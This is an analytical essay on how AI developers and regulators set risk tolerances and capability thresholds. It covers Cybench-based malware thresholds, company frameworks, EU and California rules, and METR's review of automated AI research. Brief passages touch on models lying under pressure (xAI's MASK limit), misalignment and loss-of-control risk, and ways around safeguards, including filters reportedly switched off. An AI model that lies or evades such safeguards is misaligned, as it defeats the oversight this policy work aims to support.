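Nobody can observe the malware probability directly when testing a model, so the developer has to translate its 35% and 45% limits into benchmark results. The Cybench study allows a rough translation, because its experts estimated the probability for models that could solve increasingly hard tasks. The table gives the average final estimates of the five experts who answered for every task. Group B doubted whether solving puzzles helps much in real attacks.

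| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | All five experts | Group A (three) | Group B (two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 27% | 28% | 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 36% | 42% | 27.5% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 35% | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 48% | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 58% | 72% | 38% |

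On the overall average, a model without safeguards reaches the 35% limit by the time it can solve Network Tools. Safeguards that halve the uplift move the threshold to somewhere between Unbreakable and Just Another Pickle Jail. Group A's estimates give the same two thresholds. Under Group B's estimates, a model without safeguards could solve a four-hour task without reaching the 35% limit, and the estimates never reach 45%. The choice of experts moves the threshold without safeguards from under 42 minutes to over four hours, a much larger shift than would come from changing the tolerance from $10 million to $12 million.

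The average estimate falls from 36.0% for the second task to 35.4% for the third, Unbreakable, although Unbreakable took the human teams three times as long. One expert lowered his estimate from 45% to 40% because he thought the longer task was more tedious but required less creativity. With a limit of 35.5%, a developer who applied the table mechanically would permit a model that can solve the two-hour task and forbid one that can solve only the 42-minute task. The developer should instead set the threshold at the first task where the estimate crosses the limit.

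Deriving a threshold also requires deciding what counts as solving a task. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* requires a model to succeed more than nine times out of ten. That gives experts a clear picture of the model but may be too demanding for a safety threshold. A model that solves a task in three runs out of ten will solve it at least once in ten runs 97% of the time, if the runs are independent, and a criminal can usually tell which attempt worked. Campos and colleagues ask for tests that produce an upper bound on ability and put as much effort into bringing out the model's skills as an attacker might.

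A threshold stated as an overall score, like the 60% in the fictional rule, loses some of this information. Cybench has 40 tasks, so a model could meet the threshold by solving any 24, whether or not they involve malware. A score also stops being useful once models solve almost every task. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore selects only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. Frog WAF is harder than all but four of Cybench's tasks, so a model that can solve everything up to that level already scores 90%, which leaves little room to show further progress.

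### Testing the threshold

In the example, the experts' estimates of 30–35% for the models of the time correspond to $5–10 million of added harm a year, which is just within the tolerance even without safeguards. Their estimates of 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks correspond to $15–40 million. All of that range is above the tolerance, so such a model would need safeguards whichever estimate is right.

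Safeguards must remove a third of the uplift at 40% and three quarters at 65%. Safeguards that remove half would leave between $7.5 million and $20 million of added harm, so the developer could not tell whether it had met its tolerance.

The assumption that AI affects only the malware step turns out to matter more. Suppose that a model raises the chance of working malware to 35%, exactly at the limit, and also doubles the number of attacks:

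400 × 0.10 × 0.35 × 0.10 × $50 million = $70 million

The added harm is now $45 million, four and a half times the tolerance. Lowering the malware threshold cannot bring it within the tolerance, because a model that gave no help with malware but doubled the number of attacks would still add $25 million.

The tolerance allows the model's combined effects to raise total harm from $25 million to $35 million, a factor of 1.4. If the model increased the number of attacks, the three probabilities and the damage by the same proportion, each could rise by only 7%. Nobody could detect changes that small in crime statistics, and probably not in an experiment either.

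| Change to the example | Highest acceptable chance of working malware, without safeguards |
|---|---|
| No change | 35% |
| Only 100 attacks a year, with or without AI | 45% |
| 400 attacks a year, with or without AI | 30% |
| $100 million of damage per success | 30% |
| AI raises attacks from 200 to 240 | 29% |
| AI raises attacks from 200 to 400 | None |

Two rows have 400 attacks a year but very different results. If the gangs would carry out 400 attacks anyway, only the harm from the model making those attacks more successful counts against the risk tolerance. If the model caused 200 of the attacks, all the harm from those 200 counts. So the developer needs to know why attacks are increasing as well as how many there are.

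This is a realistic problem. Across the nine scenarios they studied, Murray and colleagues generally estimated that AI would increase both the number of attacks and their chance of success. A hacking benchmark reveals little about the number of attacks, but Campos and colleagues would also monitor external risk indicators, such as growth in criminals' use of language models. In the example, evidence that AI had increased the number of attacks by 20% would lower the malware limit from 35% to 29%, even if the model had not changed.

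### Safety margins

The developer can allow for these errors by aiming below its tolerance. If it aims for half of the $10 million, the limit on working malware falls from 35% to 30%, or from 45% to 35% with safeguards that halve the uplift. But the margin has to be large enough to change what the test requires. The experts in the Cybench study saw no tasks between 7 and 42 minutes, and the 30% and 35% limits both correspond to difficulties in that gap. Unless the developer adds tasks of intermediate difficulty, the two limits give the same threshold.

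Another way is to keep the tolerance and use a deliberately high estimate of risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes using an upper quantile of a harm's probability, a value the true probability is unlikely to exceed. It also mentions using a lower quantile to avoid unnecessary regulation. For a severe and irreversible harm, the upper quantile is surely the better choice, though it will cause more false alarms.

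The developer should apply the quantile to the total harm rather than to each input. Suppose it replaced each of the example's five inputs with a value that has only a 10% chance of being too low. If the errors were independent, the chance that all five inputs were really that high or higher would be 1 in 100,000, and the threshold would be far stricter than intended. A simulation that samples all the inputs together can give the 90th percentile of the total harm.

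Developers also need a safety margin for growth in a model's abilities between tests. Those abilities can grow during training, and after release when users connect the model to better tools. Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat tests at fixed intervals and whenever training has used a set amount of additional computing power. If better tools could raise the chance of working malware by five percentage points between tests, a developer with a 45% limit should act when the measured chance reaches 40%.

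None of these margins would reliably make up for a factor that the calculation left out. Halving the tolerance protects against an estimate that is too low by a factor of two, but in the example, doubling the number of attacks raised the harm to 4.5 times the permitted level. Adding the number of attacks to the risk model would be more useful than a larger margin on the malware step.

### Expected harm and rare large losses

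A developer can meet the $10 million tolerance without meeting the fictional rule, and vice versa, because the tolerance limits average harm while the rule limits the chance of a very large loss.

In the example as it stands, every success costs $50 million, so it takes ten successes in one year to cause $500 million in losses. At the 35% limit, the gangs average 0.7 successes a year, and the chance of ten or more is about 4 in a billion if the attacks are independent. Even if every gang had working malware, the chance would be about 1 in 20,000. The 1% rule would therefore allow that situation, although expected harm would be $100 million a year, far over the developer's tolerance.

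Now suppose that 8% of successful attacks cost $500 million each and the rest cost about $11 million. The average is still $50 million, so the limit on expected harm still permits a 35% chance of working malware. But the yearly chance of at least one $500 million loss rises from 3.9% without AI to 5.4% with a model at that limit. This increase of 1.5 percentage points would exceed the 1% rule even if the rule applied only to added risk. To keep the increase below one point, the developer would have to lower the malware limit to about 31%.

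A developer worried about both kinds of harm can set both limits and use whichever gives the lower capability threshold, but the chance of large losses is harder to estimate. The experts' ranges in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describe uncertainty about the average, not how much individual attacks vary. The paper says this approach probably underestimates total risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage, and recommends modelling the extreme cases separately. In the nine-scenario study, the human experts' estimates of total risk also became more skewed towards extreme values as the imagined AI model became more capable, so an average is least informative for the most capable models, where a threshold matters most.

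Assuming that attacks succeed or fail independently is also optimistic. If one flaw in widely used software let gangs into many companies at once, ten successes in a year would be far more likely than 4 in a billion, although the average number of successes might hardly change.

### What the developer must record

Someone will eventually need to recalculate the threshold. Campos and colleagues propose a risk register that names the person responsible for each risk and lists the risk before and after safeguards, the risk and control indicators, the levels at which they apply and a plan of action. This would show that a model at a certain benchmark level needs safeguards that halve the uplift. To recalculate that level, the developer also needs to record:

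- the tolerance, the period it covers, any safety margin, and the share given to this scenario
- the number of attacks, the probability of each step and the damage per success, with their sources and dates
- which of these quantities AI could change, and which ones the calculation holds fixed
- each expert's estimates and reasons, not only the average
- the version of the benchmark, the tools and number of attempts the model had, and the success rate that counts as solving a task
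- how much uplift the safeguards remove, and how persistent the testers assumed attackers would be
- the baseline, including the AI models that attackers could already use.

The baseline is easy to overlook because it may change without anyone deciding to change it. If the developer applies its $10 million tolerance to the yearly harm each release adds, instead of to the total added since before AI, three releases could raise yearly harm from $25 million to $55 million. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", but points out that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while rivals release models with weaker safeguards.

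With these records, the developer can update its threshold quickly. Suppose gangs become better at stealing passwords, for reasons unrelated to AI, and get into 12% of the companies they attack instead of 10%. Each percentage point of malware success then adds $1.2 million of harm, and the limit for a model without safeguards falls from 35% to 33%. If the developer had recorded only "Network Tools" as its threshold, nobody could tell whether that task was still the right threshold.

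## What company policies and laws specify, and the tolerance they imply

Outsiders seldom see the calculations, if any, behind a company's capability thresholds, so they have to use its published framework to judge how much risk it accepts. The relevant parts are the harm the company wants to prevent, the capability that triggers action, the safeguard it then requires, its wording on acceptable remaining risk, and any probability of harm. A stated probability would be enough to show the company's risk tolerance. Without one, readers have to estimate the risk of the models that the framework allows the company to release.

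### Inferring a tolerance from a threshold

A model just short of the threshold can go out with ordinary safeguards, m₀, and a model past it can go out with stronger ones, m₁. The implied tolerance is at least as high as the larger of the two risks:

implied tolerance ≥ max { R(c*, m₀, e), R(c₁, m₁, e) }

Here c* is the threshold and c₁ is the most capable model that the company would still release with the stronger safeguards.

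In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey, the median expert thought that certain AI abilities would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. If a company set its threshold at those abilities and its stronger safeguards removed 90% of the added 1.2 percentage points, 0.12 points would remain, or about 1 in 800 per year. If models just short of the threshold added a quarter as much risk as unprotected models past it, they would add 0.3 points, or 3 in 1,000 per year. In this hypothetical case, the company tolerates more added risk from models just below the threshold than from safeguarded models above it. This is easy to miss because frameworks devote most of their length to models above the threshold.

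The risk a company accepts also depends on how sure it must be that a model has crossed the threshold before it acts. Two companies could publish the same threshold and accept different risks. If an unprotected model past the threshold would add a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, a company that acts only when it thinks a crossing is more likely than not accepts up to 1 in 2,000, while one that acts on a 10% suspicion accepts at most 1 in 10,000.

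### Anthropic after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. It covers harms on the scale of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic deliberately does not adopt any legal definition of catastrophe. The policy has four capability thresholds:

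- significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using chemical or biological weapons that already exist
- the ability to replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones, with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19
- enough access and skill for an AI system to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely
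- the automation, or dramatic acceleration, of research in sensitive fields, including AI itself.

For existing weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This is about as close as the policy comes to a tolerance. It limits marginal risk, and the size of the increase it allows depends on how "significantly" is read. The table applies three readings to the survey's baseline of 0.3% per year.

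| Reading of "significantly more likely" | Added risk at which it begins |
|---|---|
| A tenth more likely | 3 in 10,000 per year |
| Half as likely again | 1.5 in 1,000 per year |
| Twice as likely | 3 in 1,000 per year |

The baseline is too high for this purpose because it includes epidemics that governments might cause. But even if individuals and small teams account for only a third of it, the strictest reading allows an added risk of almost 1 in 10,000 per year. British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat that risk as the tolerable limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths, and the survey covered events at least a hundred times worse.

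Anthropic defines some other terms more exactly. A well-funded team, for example, might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's latest release cannot raise it. For research, the threshold is the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress in AI at twice the rate expected without AI's help. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, so a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met this threshold, judging by what it expects from future models. Numbers like these help to settle whether a company has crossed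 a threshold, but they don't indicate how likely a catastrophe is once it has.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made a stronger promise than the current version. If the company could not immediately put the required safeguards in place, it would act to "reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could. Nobody had put a number on "acceptable", but the promise did not depend on what other companies did.

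Anthropic (2026) announced a revised policy on 24 February that separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company no longer commits to following the industry recommendations even if its rivals do not. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

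Anthropic's firm commitments to delay now depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match their standard or delay until it can. Neither commitment applies if even one competitor at that level cannot make such an argument, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

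In the notation used for deriving thresholds, rivals always affected e, the environment in which a model operates, but now they also affect T, the risk tolerance, because Anthropic may accept a risk alongside careless competitors that it would refuse if it were alone in the lead. The collective action problem is real, and a lone pause might achieve little, but every developer can make the same argument at the same time. Nobody can say how much the tolerance loosened in February, because the old one had no number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's assessment, gives this as a reason for explicit tolerances, since a stated number makes a later weakening visible.

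Anthropic had dropped numbers before. Its 2023 policy specified a sixfold buffer, measured in computing power, between the models it tested and the point of danger. Anthropic (2026) records that tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and the company removed it in October 2024 because nobody could yet predict confidently how large it should be. That reason was probably honest, but the change removed one of the few safety margins that an outsider could check.

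Anthropic must now publish a report every three to six months on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. The policy's change log describes these reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the policy doesn't require a figure. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, give the findings in words. They rate unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

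To estimate the probability of catastrophe, a reader would have to convert these phrases to numbers and multiply them. On the standard scale for US intelligence analysts, "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%, which would put the chance of misalignment with unmitigated harm between 1% and 9%. Anthropic surely means a far lower probability, but its wording is consistent with that range.

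The reports must also explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so the tolerance rises with the benefits. In the earlier cost-benefit example, a model worth ten times as much could justify a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the policy sets no ceiling. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If the argument relies heavily on comparison with competitors' models, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must also approve the decision. A third party reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but only with procedure.

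### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its two capability levels are High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open unprecedented new ones. Before deployment, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

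OpenAI's framework uses the word "sufficiently" instead of a probability, so it is consistent with a tolerance of 1 in 100 per year or 1 in 10 million. The framework does fix part of the baseline by comparing the help a novice could get from a model at the High biological level with tools available in 2021. But it allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable protection, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

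How OpenAI treats doubt is more informative. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was about to release. A company that applies safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold accepts less risk than one that waits for proof. How much less depends on how confident testers must be to rule it out. A tester who needs 99% confidence will trigger safeguards far more often than one who needs 80%.

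Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations. The previous version defined several of these levels by additional expected harm at a severe scale, which is the vocabulary of a numerical risk tolerance, but it gave no numbers.

Google DeepMind (2025) also says that its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". But staff can explicitly record that a risk is acceptable without ever writing down what level would have been unacceptable. Version 3.1 of the framework added a set of Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, considers this an improvement, but finds the new governance section thin and says that the framework still relies on the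 company's internal judgement.

### Meta's outcomes and xAI's answer rates

In most of the twelve policies that METR compares, the company starts with a capability and considers what harm could follow, but in its *Frontier AI Framework*, first published in February 2025, Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes. It describes scenarios that could produce them, such as the automated compromise of a well-defended company network, and then assesses how much a model would help someone carry out each one.

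Under the 2025 text, Meta stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. If the model gives significant uplift without enabling the whole scenario, Meta withholds it until safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate". If the uplift is smaller, Meta can release the model. Unlike a score on a biology test, this outcome-based threshold requires the company to work out how the ability would lead to harm. A model that knows a lot of virology but cannot help with the step where attackers usually fail would not falsely trigger the threshold.

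The threshold still leaves out how many people will try. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt an attack, each with a 1 in a million chance of success. The yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000. A model that raises each person's chance to 5 in a million raises the yearly risk to about 5 in 1,000, although almost every attempt still fails and an evaluator watching a handful of volunteers would see no difference. The word "uniquely" causes another problem, because a model enables nothing uniquely if a rival's model already offers the same help. Meta's tolerance therefore depends on what is already available, and total risk can grow gradually, as it can under any limit on marginal risk.

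xAI, which SpaceX now owns, used numbers where other companies used adjectives. Its *Risk Management Framework*, in the version of August 2025, permits deployment if a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for help with things like biological weapons. For loss of control, the model must lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

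These numbers describe how a model behaves in a test. To turn an answer rate into a risk, an analyst needs two more quantities:

attacks per year = restricted queries per year × share answered × chance that an answer leads to an attack

The table fixes the share answered at 5%, xAI's limit, and varies the other two inputs. All the inputs except that limit are invented.

| Restricted queries per year | Chance that an answer leads to an attack | Expected attacks per year |
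|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 200 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |

The same limit is compatible with one attack in 2,000 years and with five attacks a year, so it cannot be a tolerance for attacks. It is lenient even as a measure of the safeguards, because someone who tries fourteen times has about an even chance of getting at least one answer if the attempts are independent. The limit also applies equally to every restricted query, although the answers to a few of them may account for nearly all the danger.

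xAI could derive a limit of this kind from a tolerance. In the earlier invented example, each company's tolerance for one scenario was 1 in 200,000 per year. With the middle row's inputs, the model could answer at most

(1 ÷ 200,000) ÷ (100,000 × 10^-6) = 1 in 20,000

restricted queries. That is a thousand times stricter than 1 in 20. With other inputs the answer would be very different, so xAI's figure might be too loose or too strict. Without a tolerance and a risk model, nobody can tell. The MASK limit is harder still to interpret, because there is no obvious way to estimate how much more likely people are to lose control of a model that lies in 40% of test cases than of one that lies in 10%.

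### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, and gives a quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion, is 54%.

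| Part of the assessment | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The last row covers setting a tolerance and turning it into measurable risk and control indicators. Every company scored below 25% on defining a tolerance, usually because it relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. These low scores suggest that defining a tolerance is partly an unsolved problem. A company can improve its governance by copying the arrangements of a rival or a bank, but no rival has a good tolerance to copy.

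The researchers have a stake in the result. They took their criteria from a risk management framework whose first two authors, Campos and Papadatos, also helped write the assessment. SaferAI also builds quantitative risk models, which would be more in demand if companies had to state tolerances. A low score therefore measures how far a company is from SaferAI's ideal, and someone who thought capability thresholds were sufficient would use other criteria or weight these differently.

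This affects the percentages more than the finding about tolerances, since anyone can check the frameworks for a probability of harm. SaferAI acknowledges other limits to its assessment. It grades companies on what they have written and not on what they do, credits them more for making a commitment than for its quality, and relies on subjective judgement in scoring. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

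SaferAI found that companies keep discretion where a risk tolerance would matter most. They write that they "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate", and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Such wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to show afterwards that it broke a commitment.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks from their most capable general-purpose models. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to set risk tiers for each main systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must lie beyond what the current model has reached. Signatories therefore have to choose their next threshold before they have a model that crosses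 it. Adding risk estimates to a tier's definition is optional.

Under the Code, each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. Signatories must "describe and justify" how they will determine whether a risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be qualitative. A company could define a tier, rate the probability of harm as "unlikely" and argue that an unlikely harm of that kind is acceptable.

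The duty to justify is nevertheless more than American law requires. If the European Commission's AI Office rejected one company's justification and accepted another's, the two decisions would put bounds on the level of risk it tolerates in practice. A tolerance might emerge this way without legislation, but companies would learn of it slowly, and only if the AI Office published its reasons.

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show that it does in some other way.

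### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law specifies severity with numbers, but its only guide to likelihood is the word "material," which it does not define with a probability.

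In California, a company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives companies a reason to stay vague, because the state's attorney general could test a promise to keep the risk below 1 in a million per year much more easily than a promise of appropriate safeguards. The fine is also small compared with the EU's maximum, which is $3 billion for a company with a turnover of $100 billion.

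Anthropic used nearly the same definition in a bill it drafted for Congress, which leaked in October 2026. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the text, which again refers to a "foreseeable and material risk". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the wording came directly from California law, but conceded it might be time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

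| Document | Severity | Wording on likelihood or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the draft federal bill | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| xAI's framework (2025) | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion of damage | "Foreseeable and non-trivial" |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | "Sufficiently minimize" |
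| Anthropic's policy (2026) | Existential threats or destabilisation of global systems | Not "significantly more likely" |

Setting a minimum severity but no probability treats very different risks alike. An incident that seriously injures 51 people and one that kills five million both meet the American definition, although a sensible tolerance would allow the first far more often than the second. The definition also requires a single incident, so it excludes harm that accumulates. If a hundred separate attacks each killed 40 people, 4,000 would die, but none of the attacks would reach the casualty limit.

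The draft bill goes further than California's law by letting federal officials block a model, but only if the threat is imminent and no alternative could prevent a catastrophe as the bill defines it. Many AI risks are steady and never imminent. If a model had a constant 1% yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe, the chance in any particular week would be about 1 in 5,000. An official might find it hard to call that imminent, even though the chance over ten years would be nearly 10%. The bill could therefore imply a much higher tolerance for this kind of risk than its casualty figure suggests.

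Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called the conditions for intervention an "absurdly high bar". The draft would also stop states from enforcing tougher safety laws. Cimino defended the draft by saying that companies would remain liable for harm and the government would keep its other tools. These would matter more for compensation after a disaster than for preventing one.

Anthropic's chief executive has since suggested broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would be built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole field. He writes that developers can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them "very small", so a statute based on his proposal would still need someone to decide how small the risks must be.

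### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed the first deadlines, which apply to four goals of the accord. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding.

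By 31 December each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. There is no penalty for missing the date, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. A roadmap of technical controls for areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity is also due by the end of the year, according to *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 中财网. Minimum standards for internal controls should follow by the end of January, and board reviews are also set for January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

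None of the announced goals requires a limit on the probability of harm. The companies could still include one in the January standards, but a minimum standard for controls would more naturally specify safeguards, such as who may access a model's weights or how quickly staff must respond to a new way of bypassing its protections. In Campos and colleagues' terms, those would be control indicators that aren't based on a risk tolerance.

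This matters for the auditors, who will start work before the standards are ready. An auditor can check whether a company has a particular safeguard and whether it works as described. But to judge whether the safeguard is strong enough, the auditor needs to know how much risk the company is allowed to leave in place. Without that limit, the auditor has to rely on a personal view. If the standards require the same safeguards at all six companies, they will imply a different tolerance for each, because the same safeguards leave more risk when the model is more capable.

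## Checking a capability threshold against what happens

An auditor who does not know how much risk a company may accept can still check whether the assumptions behind its capability threshold hold. A threshold derived from a risk estimate assumes certain safeguards, a certain environment, tests that measure the right ability, and a risk model that includes the ways harm actually happens. Events in 2026, many of them at Anthropic, cast doubt on all four assumptions. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals, because it publishes far more about its own failures than they do.

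### Past the threshold at low risk

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers the company's models up to 15 July. Anthropic judged that they had not reached its threshold for automated AI research and that the risk of catastrophe from such research was low. METR checked this part of the report with access to a private version and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

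Both can be true because the threshold measures the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the review, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold is met when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling of that pace. Automation must plausibly be the cause, rather than, say, more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that such a doubling is a "potential early warning" and not evidence that the threat has arrived. The company is most worried about a feedback loop that would multiply effective computing power by between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

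These figures give a rough idea of how early the warning comes. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, as in Anthropic's example, a year that multiplies it by M contains

ln M ÷ ln 9

normal years of progress.

| Growth in effective computing power in one year | Normal years of progress |
|---|---|
| 9 times | 1 |
| 81 times (the threshold) | 2 |
| 1,000 times | 3.1 |
| 10 billion times | 10.5 |

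A company exactly at the threshold is still below the range that worries Anthropic most, but the gap between 2 and 3.1 isn't large.

The case that Anthropic had crossed the threshold comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which uses an index that combines models' results on many benchmarks. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities had advanced roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. Someone looking only at public models could see a steady pace with a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in April. Adding the recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

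There are reasons to doubt METR's estimate. Its interval runs from 1.3 to 3. If the index tracks effective computing power, a year at the low end would multiply the index by 17, and a year at the high end would multiply it by 729. The estimate also includes three months of progress that came after the July models. Anthropic did not believe that AI had caused the jump to Mythos Preview, and in August it said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

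"Plausible" seems about right for July. The word "expect" in the definition probably matters more than the exact speed-up, since a company can cross the threshold based on a forecast, as Anthropic did in its November filing. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before that filing, the model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the system card is about a model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Testing a single model could not have settled where the research was heading.

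Finding out late that a model has crossed a threshold can do damage even while risk is low. Anthropic planned to have certain protections ready by the time its models reached this threshold. They included complete central logs of critical AI development, which AI would search for problems, and an internal team better at finding ways around the safeguards than everyone in its public reward programme combined. In August, Mowshowitz thought the company was not close to having all of them. If its models did cross the threshold in July, Anthropic took nearly four months to announce it, and the protections were probably late too.

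How much time an early warning buys depends on how fast the acceleration feeds on itself. Cotra reasons that researchers' labour is only one input to progress, so doubling the overall pace takes a much larger increase in labour. In her simplest model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of new ideas = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

She estimates that doubling overall progress requires new ideas to come two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour if computing power is unchanged. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so she puts the labour multiple needed today at perhaps ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff have informally reported. Better models would then raise it further.

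The result is sensitive to the square root. If the formula used a cube root instead, tripling the rate of new ideas would take 27 times the labour rather than nine, and the loop would build much more slowly. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis as well. METR had accepted the company's conclusion but doubted its grounds before, when it reviewed the February Risk Report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate.

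### When the threshold moves

Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds between the February and August reports. Mowshowitz finds the new definition for AI research harder to parse than the old one, but acceptable. It is clearer about what counts, though, because a company that speeds up only by buying more chips does not meet it.

The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons changed more. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the groups in question. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic writes that its models may give such groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. If so, the models may well have met the old threshold.

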